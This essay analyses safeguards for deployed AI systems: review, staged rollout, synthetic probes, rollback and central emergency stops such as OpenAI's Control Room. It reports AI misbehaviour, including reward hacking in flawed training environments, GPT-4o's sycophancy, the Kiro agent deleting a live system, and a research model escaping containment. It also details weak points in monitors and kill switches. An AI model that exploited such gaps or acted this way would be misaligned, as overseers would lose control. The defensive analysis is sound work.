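Approvers get used to saying yes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), developers are so busy that they skim many code changes instead of reading them carefully. At Anthropic, only 16% of changes used to receive substantive comments. Many of the others presumably needed none, so the figure does not show how many reviewers approved changes without reading them. A company could measure that directly by occasionally submitting a proposal that would plainly weaken a safeguard and setting the system to cancel it if anyone approves.

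Reviewers also overrule correct warnings. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where a model earns rewards for success. Some contain flaws that let the model cheat or make the task impossible to do honestly, and Anthropic has found that these flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do. In August 2026 the company disclosed that reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and that flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

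Anthropic does not report how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. The workload may have contributed, because by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for various problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. That should reduce false alarms, but an owner usually wants an environment back in training, so someone else should make the final decision on whether to dismiss a flag.

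Dismissing a flag can weaken a safeguard, so a company could require a second person to approve the dismissal. Doing this for every flag would double the work of reviewers who are already behind. It might be enough to require a second approval for the most serious flags and a random sample of the rest.

A second approver, however careful, is little help if both people believe the same wrong thing. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports on a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon attributed one incident to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer who checked the plan against the same wiki would probably have approved it. Similarly, an approver who believed that "internal" traffic came only from employees would have seen nothing wrong with exempting it from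 Anthropic's classifiers. A list of the accounts that had used the exemption in the past week would have been better evidence of where the traffic came from than the label.

### How much review catches

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, built on Claude, that now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can be merged into the main version. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and concluded that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them.

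All of these bugs had reached the public, so any checks in place at the time had missed them. The figure therefore estimates what automated review would add to those checks, not how many defects review catches in total. It comes from a test on past incidents, and Anthropic does not separate bugs that weakened safeguards from those that only broke a feature.

After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of changes with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though they may not have checked every finding they left unmarked.

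Short changes matter most in this kind of review, because a threshold or flag is usually set in one line. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer admitted they would not have caught it. The reviewer still has to understand what the line controls. Changing a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 is valid code, and only someone with the test results can tell whether it is a bad idea.

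### Changes that AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but someone still has to review them. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take four hours.

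Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. The company already runs an automated review on changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Such a review could catch a bad edit to a routing program, but it would miss a threshold that somebody changes directly in a configuration store, because that change never goes through a merge.

#### The AWS outage

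An agent that can act as well as write code may use its operator's permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report on Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to the *Financial Times*, AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the person using them, and the engineers did not need the second approval normally required. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool.

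Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers what they spend, and only in one region. Amazon calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It also points out that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting.

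No AI safeguard was involved. Whether the agent or the engineer was to blame makes little difference for separation of duties, because either way one employee's role was enough to take down a live service. Kiro's request for authorisation would not have changed that if the same engineer answered it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer".

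#### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

SLSA's two-party rule requires both parties to be human, so an AI reviewer cannot be one of them. If an engineer has an agent write a change and then approves it, only one person has agreed to it. The standard lets a company permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between projects, if the robot acts only in defined contexts and no one person can control its identity or its code. A general coding agent fits this exemption badly because one engineer's instructions can largely determine what it does, even if its code is well protected.

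Anthropic's review tool also leaves it to a person to approve changes. This seems right for safeguards at present. Under NIST's dual authorisation, the two people are accountable for the change, and nobody can hold a model accountable in the same way.

Review may also fail if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Anthropic's estimate of one third came from incidents in code that it attributes to its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the code. A Claude reviewer may share the blind spots of the Claude model that wrote the code, and another company's model might share fewer of them. The model version can matter too. Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code caching bug that Opus 4.6 missed.

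An AI reviewer is more independent of a change's author if the author cannot choose its model, edit its instructions or include text addressed to it in the change. It also needs the power to block changes, and a human from another team should decide any appeal. It should not run on the serving stack whose changes it reviews, because one faulty release could then impair both the product's safeguards and the review of the next release. Even with these protections, it works best as an additional check before a human approver, who should see its objections as well as its verdict.

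### Delay and benefit

Approval slows people down. Anthropic's automated review takes about 20 minutes on average, and a human approver may take hours to reply. After the outages at Amazon's shopping site, the executive in charge planned to add "controlled friction" to changes to the site's most critical parts, according to internal documents described by Roytburg. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

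Requiring a second approval only for changes to safeguards adds little work. If a developer makes 500 such changes a year and each takes an approver 15 minutes, approvers spend 125 hours a year on them, or about three working weeks. Requiring a second approval for every change an AI writes would take far more time, and approvers would probably skim more.

The benefit of a second approval depends on what goes wrong. If one of those 500 changes accidentally disables every safeguard and nobody notices for 30 days, the safeguards are off for about 8.2% of the year. If approval catches a third of such mistakes, the average falls to 5.5%. A daily synthetic probe that reveals the fault within a day would alone lower it to about 0.27%, and using both would lower it to 0.18%. The one-third figure is a guess taken from Anthropic's bug figures, but approval would have to catch about 97% of the mistakes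 to match the probe.

The probe is less useful against a deliberate change. An employee who wants the filters off for an hour can switch them back on before the next test, or leave them on for the test account. If a second person had to approve the change, the employee would first have to deceive or recruit that person.

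## Staged rollout and why it can miss a safety failure

Staged rollout releases a change to growing shares of machines or users, with checks between the steps, which limits the damage if reviewers have approved a faulty change. It works well against changes that crash the service, but a change that weakens a safeguard is harder to detect because the service keeps running and may even seem to have improved.

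### The steps of a staged rollout

Suppose a developer has retrained a classifier. Engineers first run it in a test environment, a copy of the system without real users. They should notice there if it won't start or if it crashes on long messages. But the copy never matches the live system exactly, and testers can't think of everything users will send.

The engineers then send a small share of real traffic, perhaps 1%, to machines running the new classifier. They call this first group a canary. The rest of the traffic stays on the old classifier and serves as a control group.

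After releasing an update to the first group, engineers wait to see whether faults appear. A crash may appear within seconds, but some faults appear only under the load of a busy afternoon. The caching bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a half-hour wait would have missed it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, recommends making the first group large enough and the wait long enough to represent the full release, and running only one such test at a time. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder for Anthropic to reproduce.

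After the wait, the engineers compare the two groups. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by about one percentage point, which could look like ordinary variation. Measured separately, the group on the new version has a 20% error rate and the control group almost none. Comparing the new version with the previous day's traffic is less reliable than using a control group, since people use a service differently at weekends.

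If the new version does no worse than the old one, the release software extends it to perhaps 10% of traffic, then half, then all of it, waiting and comparing the two versions at each stage. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the software stops the release and restores the old version. Google recommends judging a small first stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and leaving subtler measures to larger stages. It suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because more measures cause more false alarms, and staff start to ignore the process if false alarms are frequent.

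The comparison can miss a fault if both groups depend on the faulty part. If the new release writes a bad threshold into a configuration store that every classifier reads, the control group gets worse too and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service. This is a serious weakness for safeguards, because the shared systems that let one fault disable several layers can also carry it into the control group.

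### Why configuration often skips the steps

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, releases new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those who don't pay. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company did not release configuration changes this way. A changed setting reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

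Cloudflare rolled out changes almost instantly because attackers change tactics quickly and customers want new security rules to work at once. But after two outages in three weeks, it concluded that this speed was rarely necessary.

AI developers have a similar reason to hurry. If someone publishes a prompt that gets past a classifier, a six-hour rollout leaves many users able to exploit it for most of that time. But rushing changes that strengthen a safeguard, and staging only those that weaken one, is risky because a protective change can crash the system that applies it. Two of the three outages below began with updates to security products. Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw, and it stopped traffic for 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes.

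### Three changes that reached everyone at once

#### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released new detection rules separately, as data files, without those stages.

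A version of CrowdStrike's program released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says the mismatch went unnoticed for so long partly because the tests and the earliest rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The program therefore never looked for the missing value. Four rules released in March and April worked as expected, and CrowdStrike relied partly on that record when it released two more.

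One of the new rules required a specific value in field 21. The software that checked rules before release also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

#### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's cloud service uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced on the status page of its customer Ventrata (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025), Google added new quota checks on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. The code could not handle a blank field, but no existing policy triggered the faulty part, so the release went smoothly.

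Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google copies quota policies around the world within seconds because customers' limits apply globally. Service Control read the new policy in every region and crashed repeatedly. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40 minutes. But recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where programs overloaded a database as they restarted.

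In both cases, the buggy code had already passed a staged rollout because nothing during the rollout ran the faulty part. Bugs in safety code are especially likely to be missed this way, because few users send the requests it is meant to handle. If one request in 100,000 concerns nerve agents, a first stage that handles 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of receiving one.

#### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

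Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to give each request a bot score, which customers can use in rules that block automated visitors. A file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Cloudflare's software generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The query that built the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the same columns from a second database. This increased the number of features in the file from about 60 to more than 200, which exceeded the software's limit of 200.

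Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one. The new version did not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old version kept serving traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Rules meant to block bots therefore blocked many real people, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

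Checking error rates in the first rollout group would have revealed the fault in the new proxy within minutes but missed it in the old one. Comparing average bot scores would have revealed it in both. AI harm classifiers often use a scale on which zero means harmless. If such a classifier failed like the old proxy and scored every request zero, it would let them all through without producing an error.

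Cloudflare was changing database permissions one part of the database at a time, so each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part ran the query. The network recovered and failed again several times, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Staging the permissions change gave little protection because a single bad file still went to the whole network.

The fault also impaired several of Cloudflare's other protections. Its test for human visitors failed to load. Its login service failed closed, turning away most users but letting nobody in unchecked. Its email filter kept working but lost a source of information and became worse at spotting spam.

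| Outage | What changed | How it spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A file of detection rules | To Windows computers with a recent version that were online during the 78 minutes | 78 minutes until withdrawal; about 99% of the usual computers were back online ten days later |
| Google Cloud | A quota policy with blank fields | To every region within seconds | 40 minutes to disable the faulty code; up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover |
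| Cloudflare | A file of features for bot detection | To the whole network, with a new file every five minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic; nearly 6 hours for everything |

Staging the data files would probably have prevented most of the harm in all three cases, because crashes are easy to detect. Google's staff were working on the problem within two minutes, and one of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the fault three minutes after the first customer errors. Even a ten-minute first stage would have stopped either fault from reaching most users.

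All three companies promised to release such data gradually. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had built a system to do this, with automatic checks and rollback. It expects the system would now detect the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic.

### A faulty configuration that passed every stage

Releasing configuration in stages can still fail to prevent an outage. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two outages at a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. The service already released customers' configurations in stages, with limits on errors and delays at each stage.

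On 9 October 2025, these checks blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed them while cleaning up the affected records by hand. On 29 October, another faulty configuration passed every check because it caused a crash only later, when the software cleared old settings from memory. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the saved copy meant for recovery.

Microsoft now makes servers finish processing each configuration before they report success. It also lengthened the waits between rollout stages, so a change that used to reach every site in 5 to 10 minutes took about 45 minutes in December 2025. For shared security data, such as lists of known attack patterns, it waits more than 12 hours. An AI developer might likewise set different waits for an urgent classifier fix and a routine threshold change.

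### Updates outside the release process

Some changes reach live machines without anyone deciding to release them that day. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a daily operating system update on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted a program that manages network connections. The program conflicted with OpenAI's own networking software, and the affected servers lost all their network routes. According to OpenAI, errors peaked at about 35% of requests in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, and service did not fully recover until 3 p.m. the next day.

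OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on those servers so that it could schedule them itself. It reports no effect on safeguards, but if its classifiers had run on the same servers, they could have lost their connections in the same update. A developer that carefully stages its own releases still needs to know what else can change its machines.

A later outage at Google did involve an AI safeguard, the safety filtering service shared by all Gemini models. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change caused the service to lose capacity when it received certain requests. Google Cloud (2026) says customers in the United States and on the global service saw more overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the old configuration. Google promised mandatory checks during future rollouts.

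Google's account mentions failed requests but no unfiltered answers, so the service seems to have failed closed, at least mostly. Failing closed probably helped engineers find the fault quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

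According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update trained the model with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

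The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received it with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update.

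The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday.

A larger or longer A/B test might not have helped. Training had made the model better at winning approval, and the test partly measured approval, so more data could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The expert testers had noticed something the test results didn't show. It is hard to stop a release because of a vague feeling, but that feeling would have justified writing a specific test before going ahead.

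OpenAI now considers blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

As far as OpenAI's account shows, the update weakened one trained behaviour and left the other safeguards alone, so this was not a common-mode failure. But a release that disabled a classifier could pass an A/B test in a similar way, because users would get fewer refusals and slightly faster answers. Their ratings might rise while computing costs fell. Software that checks only for worsening metrics would approve that release. The software should also stop a release when refusals or blocks fall sharply without an explanation.

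### How much a small first group can show

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to a new version. If serious violations normally occur once in 100,000 requests, the new version would produce about one a day at the normal rate and about two if it doubled that rate.

Chance alone can easily hide that difference. If violations occur independently, the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is m is:

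P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With one violation expected, the first group has two or more on 26% of days. With two expected, it has one or none on 41% of days. The table shows how well different alarms would work.

| Share and duration of the first group | Expected violations, normal and doubled | Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Doubling detected |
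|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for one day | 1 and 2 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 1% of traffic for ten days | 10 and 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 10% of traffic for one day | 10 and 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |

Larger changes are easier to detect. If the new version caused ten times as many violations, the one-day alarm would go off 99% of the time. To detect a doubling reliably, the developer has to run the test for longer or on more people, and either way about ten extra serious violations occur during the test. The test is still worth running, because without a staged rollout the new version would cause about 100 extra violations every day.

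The calculation also assumes that the developer finds every violation. If reviewers find only half, the test needs twice as many requests. If the release also stops the logs, the count falls to zero, but a zero count also occurs by chance on 37% of normal days in the 1% group. With ten violations expected, a zero count would be so unlikely that the developer should stop the release.

A staged rollout can also miss a safety failure because of who gets the update first. Companies often release to their own employees first, but employees send few harmful requests. If the company exempts internal traffic from its classifiers, as Anthropic did, employees' requests might not go through the safeguard at all.

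A developer can detect a failure sooner by counting a more common event. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries in real traffic. At that rate, a first group with 100,000 requests a day would have about 50 mistaken blocks. If blocks stopped, the developer could be fairly confident within about three hours that something was wrong. But most of these blocks are false alarms, so the count could stay steady even if the classifier could no longer recognise one kind of weapon.

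A developer can also copy live requests to the new version without showing users its answers, a method Google calls traffic teeing. If all ten million requests were copied, a doubling of the violation rate would raise the expected count from 100 violations a day to 200. The method roughly doubles the computation, and a person or a program still has to judge the answers. It becomes less realistic in long conversations, because each user message responds to the old version's answer.

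### What synthetic probes can and cannot detect

A developer can send synthetic harmful requests as probes instead of waiting for a rare real one. Suppose a working classifier has a 95% chance of blocking each probe. If its misses are independent, five probes will all get through only about three times in ten million (0.05⁵), so a developer who sees this happen can conclude that the classifier is almost certainly off or broken.

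The independence assumption can fail when probes are similar. Five versions of the same question might all exploit one gap in the classifier's training, and the chance that all five get through could then be close to 5%. Probes that vary in subject and style give stronger evidence.

The developer also needs to record what each layer did. Suppose the classifier is off but the model's trained refusals still stop 95% of harmful requests. If the test checks only whether a harmful answer came back, all five probes will pass 77% of the time. A record of the classifier's verdict would reveal the failure on the first probe.

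Probes are much less useful against partial loss. The table shows how often five independent probes would trigger two possible alarms.

| Share of harmful requests the classifier blocks | Alarm if all five get through | Alarm if two or more get through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (normal) | 0.00003% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 66% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The stricter alarm detects a complete loss but almost never detects a fall to 60%. The looser one detects that fall two-thirds of the time, but it would also produce six or seven false alarms a day if the developer ran five fresh probes every five minutes. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, requires roughly 150 probes. A developer could run that many before each stage of a release and use the five-probe test continuously.

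Repeating the same five probes avoids most false alarms, because a stable classifier gives nearly the same scores each time. But the test covers only those five requests, so a classifier could keep blocking them after it can no longer recognise harmful requests in Polish, or harmful material in the middle of a long document.

Probes also have to reach the machines running the new release, so the developer should send them to the first group that receives it. They need to cover every route to the model, including exempt accounts. With six routes, four kinds of harm and five probes for each combination, a full round takes 120 requests, which costs very little. But if a release opens a new route, that route has no probes until someone adds them.

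## Rollback and emergency stops that depend on the failed system

When a synthetic probe shows that a release has broken a safeguard, engineers have to restore the earlier version or stop the model. Both may be impossible if the tools for doing so depend on the part that has broken, a problem called a circular dependency. For example, the only way to switch off a model may be through an admin page that checks staff passwords with the permission service that has just crashed. This dependency is easy to overlook because the page works normally until the service fails.

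### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces an outage of all the company's services to a program meant to make them more reliable. The program collected telemetry, or measurements, about the control planes of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters.

The program's configuration made every server in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of servers. OpenAI had run the program in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, but a cluster 50 times as large would have produced about 2,500 times the load. OpenAI's engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the program would need in each cluster, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

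The servers that answer users can run largely without the control plane, but they find one another through DNS, a directory that turns names into network addresses. DNS depended on the control plane. Each server kept copies of recent addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes. Most services still looked healthy during that time, so the rollout continued. As the copies expired, the servers requested new ones from DNS, which put even more load on the control plane.

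| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The release process installs the program on all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers see the first minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic to healthier clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
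| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

The engineers found the cause three minutes after the first alert, but they needed another 80 minutes to recover a single cluster. They only had to delete the new program, but doing so required the control plane, which the program had overloaded.

The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters so that fewer servers sent requests, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface to stop new requests, and gave the control plane more computing power. Blocking access at the network was useful because it did not require a response from the overloaded machines. They eventually regained enough control to delete the program. Some clusters still needed manual work because so many services were restarting and downloading files at the same time.

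OpenAI admitted that it had no guaranteed way to reach an overloaded control plane. It promised to build "break-glass" access, an emergency route for when the normal one fails. It also promised to release infrastructure settings in stages, deliberately install bad changes to test whether its systems reversed them, and practise replacing a whole cluster quickly.

OpenAI also promised to let the servers that answer users run for longer without the control plane. That makes outages less likely, but it also means a chatbot could keep answering for longer with a broken filter that nobody can fix. OpenAI reports no harm to safeguards in December 2024, but a developer that separates its servers from the control plane needs a way to stop its models without it.

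### Cloudflare's off switch

In Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, engineers could use their off switch, but using it caused the failure. During the firewall change that began the incident, they also turned off an internal tool for testing firewall rules because they did not need the tool at the time. They used a near-instant configuration system that Cloudflare was already reviewing after its outage of 18 November.

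In the Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025, the switch disabled a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. A later step in the program then tried to read a value that did not exist, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. Staff had followed a written procedure that had worked in earlier incidents. But the Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) quotes Cloudflare as saying it had never used the switch on this type of rule.

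Converge Digest, a trade news site, reports that the fault affected only the older version of Cloudflare's proxy and that engineers ended the outage by reversing the change. The engineers could evidently still reach their controls, which is probably why the outage lasted only 25 minutes, while OpenAI's lasted hours.

Surfing Complexity still strongly favours off switches, on the grounds that systems will always behave in unexpected ways and staff need to be able to change them while they run. That seems right, but a switch that has worked on one kind of component may fail on another. An AI developer might have switched off a whole model many times but never just the second stage of a two-stage classifier. If the first stage flags a request while the second is off, the stack may wait for a verdict that never comes, or treat the missing verdict as a pass.

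Cloudflare also plans to replace fail-closed logic in critical parts of its network, according to Converge Digest. This suits a company that mostly carries harmless web traffic. An AI developer that copied the policy for its weapons classifier would let requests through unchecked when the classifier failed.

### How restoring an older version can remove protection

The old version of a system worked when it was last in use, but other things have changed since. Old weights lack any safety training the developer added later, so tricks that the newer model was trained to refuse may work on the old one.

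Restoring old settings can be just as risky. Suppose a developer's previous classifier scored most harmful requests above 0.9, and the developer blocked anything above 0.8. The new classifier scores harmful requests between 0.4 and 0.7, so the developer lowered the threshold to 0.3. If someone restores last month's settings file but not the old classifier, the threshold returns to 0.8 and the new classifier blocks almost nothing.

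Developers fit a linear probe to one model's activations, so its scores could be little better than random on a model with different weights. Anthropic's newer design uses such a probe in both stages of screening, so restoring an older model without its matching probe could weaken both stages.

A bad system prompt can also stay in use after it is rolled back. Servers may keep a copy in memory after the configuration store reverts to the previous text, and a long conversation may keep using the bad prompt until it ends. Stored copies also prolonged OpenAI's permissions fault in October 2025. xAI made the opposite mistake in July 2025, when an update restored retired instructions and caused Grok to produce antisemitic posts.

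Sometimes the saved version is also faulty. In Microsoft's outage of 29 October 2025, the bad configuration had replaced the copy that engineers kept for recovery.

### A safe order for one rollback

Suppose release 8 of a chatbot contains a new model, system prompt and classifier. The new model turns out to miss half of all harmful requests, whereas the model in release 7 missed 5%. The new classifier works well and misses 5%. The old one misses 30%, because it does not recognise a trick that has since become popular. If the layers fail independently, the possible combinations perform as follows:

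| Model and prompt | Classifier | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Release 8 | Release 8 | 2.5% |
| Release 8 | Release 7 | 15% |
| Release 7 | Release 7 | 1.5% |
| Release 7 | Release 8 | 0.25% |

The obvious command, "restore release 7", would bring back the older, weaker classifier along with the older model. The classifier is probably much smaller than the model and would load sooner, so for several minutes the faulty model would run behind the weaker classifier, and 15% of harmful requests would get through. Even after the rollback finished, the share getting through would be six times as high as if the developer had kept the new classifier.

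A safer order is:

1. Pause automatic releases, so that nothing reinstalls release 8 halfway through, and save the current settings and logs for the investigation.
2. Keep the new classifier running and lower its threshold. It will block more harmless requests for an hour or so, but it will also catch more of what the faulty model would have answered.
3. Load the old model on machines that have no users, with its own chat template, system prompt and linear probe. Copy in any safety instructions that staff have added to the prompt since release 7, and start with empty caches.
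4. Connect the new classifier to those machines. Send synthetic probes through them and check the result from each layer separately, because the classifier has not guarded this model before.
5. Move traffic across in stages. Each request should go either to the complete old set or to the complete new one, so that the old prompt never reaches the new model.
6. Shut down the machines that run the faulty model, and only then return the threshold to normal.

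The order changes if the classifier itself is faulty. The developer can then start the old classifier alongside the new one and block whatever either flags. It should remove the new one only after synthetic probes show that the old one works.

For the most serious harms, 2.5% may be too much to accept even for an hour. In that case, the developer should stop the model, or at least block the dangerous subject, before starting the rollback.

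### OpenAI's Control Room

An emergency stop that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may not work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how, on 20 September 2026, a research model got around the limits on its internet access. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

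In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central stop for research machines that covers agents working in training, testing and data processing. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. 日本時事新聞 adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

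Putting the check in the inference engine is a strong choice because a model cannot produce another token without an engine, so it cannot keep going by ignoring a shutdown message. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. Control Room partly addresses this problem for models that run only on OpenAI's own engines, but it could not stop a copy on someone else's computers. Stopping the model's output also would not end a program that an agent had already started, such as a script that deletes files. The developer would also have to shut down the agent's sandbox and cancel its access keys.

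#### Where the 35 seconds come from

According to 凤凰网, the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. An engine can briefly reuse a recent approval without checking again. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

Caching permissions greatly reduces traffic. If 10,000 jobs each renewed their permission every 35 seconds, Control Room would receive about 290 checks a second, compared with 10,000 if they renewed every second. A cached permission can also keep a job running during a brief network fault. One way to stop jobs faster without such frequent checks is to send each stop order directly to the engines and keep the regular check as a backup for engines that miss it.

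The 35-second delay starts only when Control Room receives an order. In the September case, a working automatic stop with the same delay would have ended the run within about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Making that stop instant would have saved only another 35 seconds, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection.

#### When Control Room or its monitor fails

Control Room fails closed, even if someone turns it off or tampers with it. 凤凰网 reports that this rule applies to all research on OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company is extending it to other research. The models that serve the public run on a more centralised system, which has its own way to withdraw a model.

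In December 2024, OpenAI's engineers needed a working control plane to remove the faulty program that had disabled it. Under Control Room's rule, the models stop automatically if the central system is lost, so staff don't need that system to stop them.

The monitoring system needs a similar rule. If it crashes, it sends no job IDs, and a working Control Room could let every job continue. A developer can prevent this by making each job's permission to run expire unless the monitor has recently confirmed that it is still checking that job.

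### The case for and against a central stop

A central stop can act quickly and everywhere, and it can also be precise. If staff know which job is dangerous, they can stop it by its ID and leave the rest running. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters across a whole class of runs, including those that could execute code. This was sensible because the company did not know which other runs were dangerous, but it also halted harmless work.

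The main objection to a central stop is that it is one more shared component, and an unusually powerful one. If Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time, the research that depends on it would stop for about nine hours a year. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that, but it would be harder for a public service that people use for urgent medical questions. A mistyped order or an intruder could also stop thousands of jobs.

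A fault that makes every engine accept every job would be worse, because research would continue as usual and nobody would notice until the developer tried to use its stop and it failed. Frequent false stops could gradually lead to the same result, as frustrated researchers ask for exemptions and keep them.

For the most capable models, the benefits of a central stop seem to outweigh these risks, provided there is another way to stop them. The alternative in September was to rely on a person to notice that the automatic shutdown had failed and end the run by hand. A cruder backup, such as cutting network and power to a group of machines, would still be useful if a bad update reached every engine.

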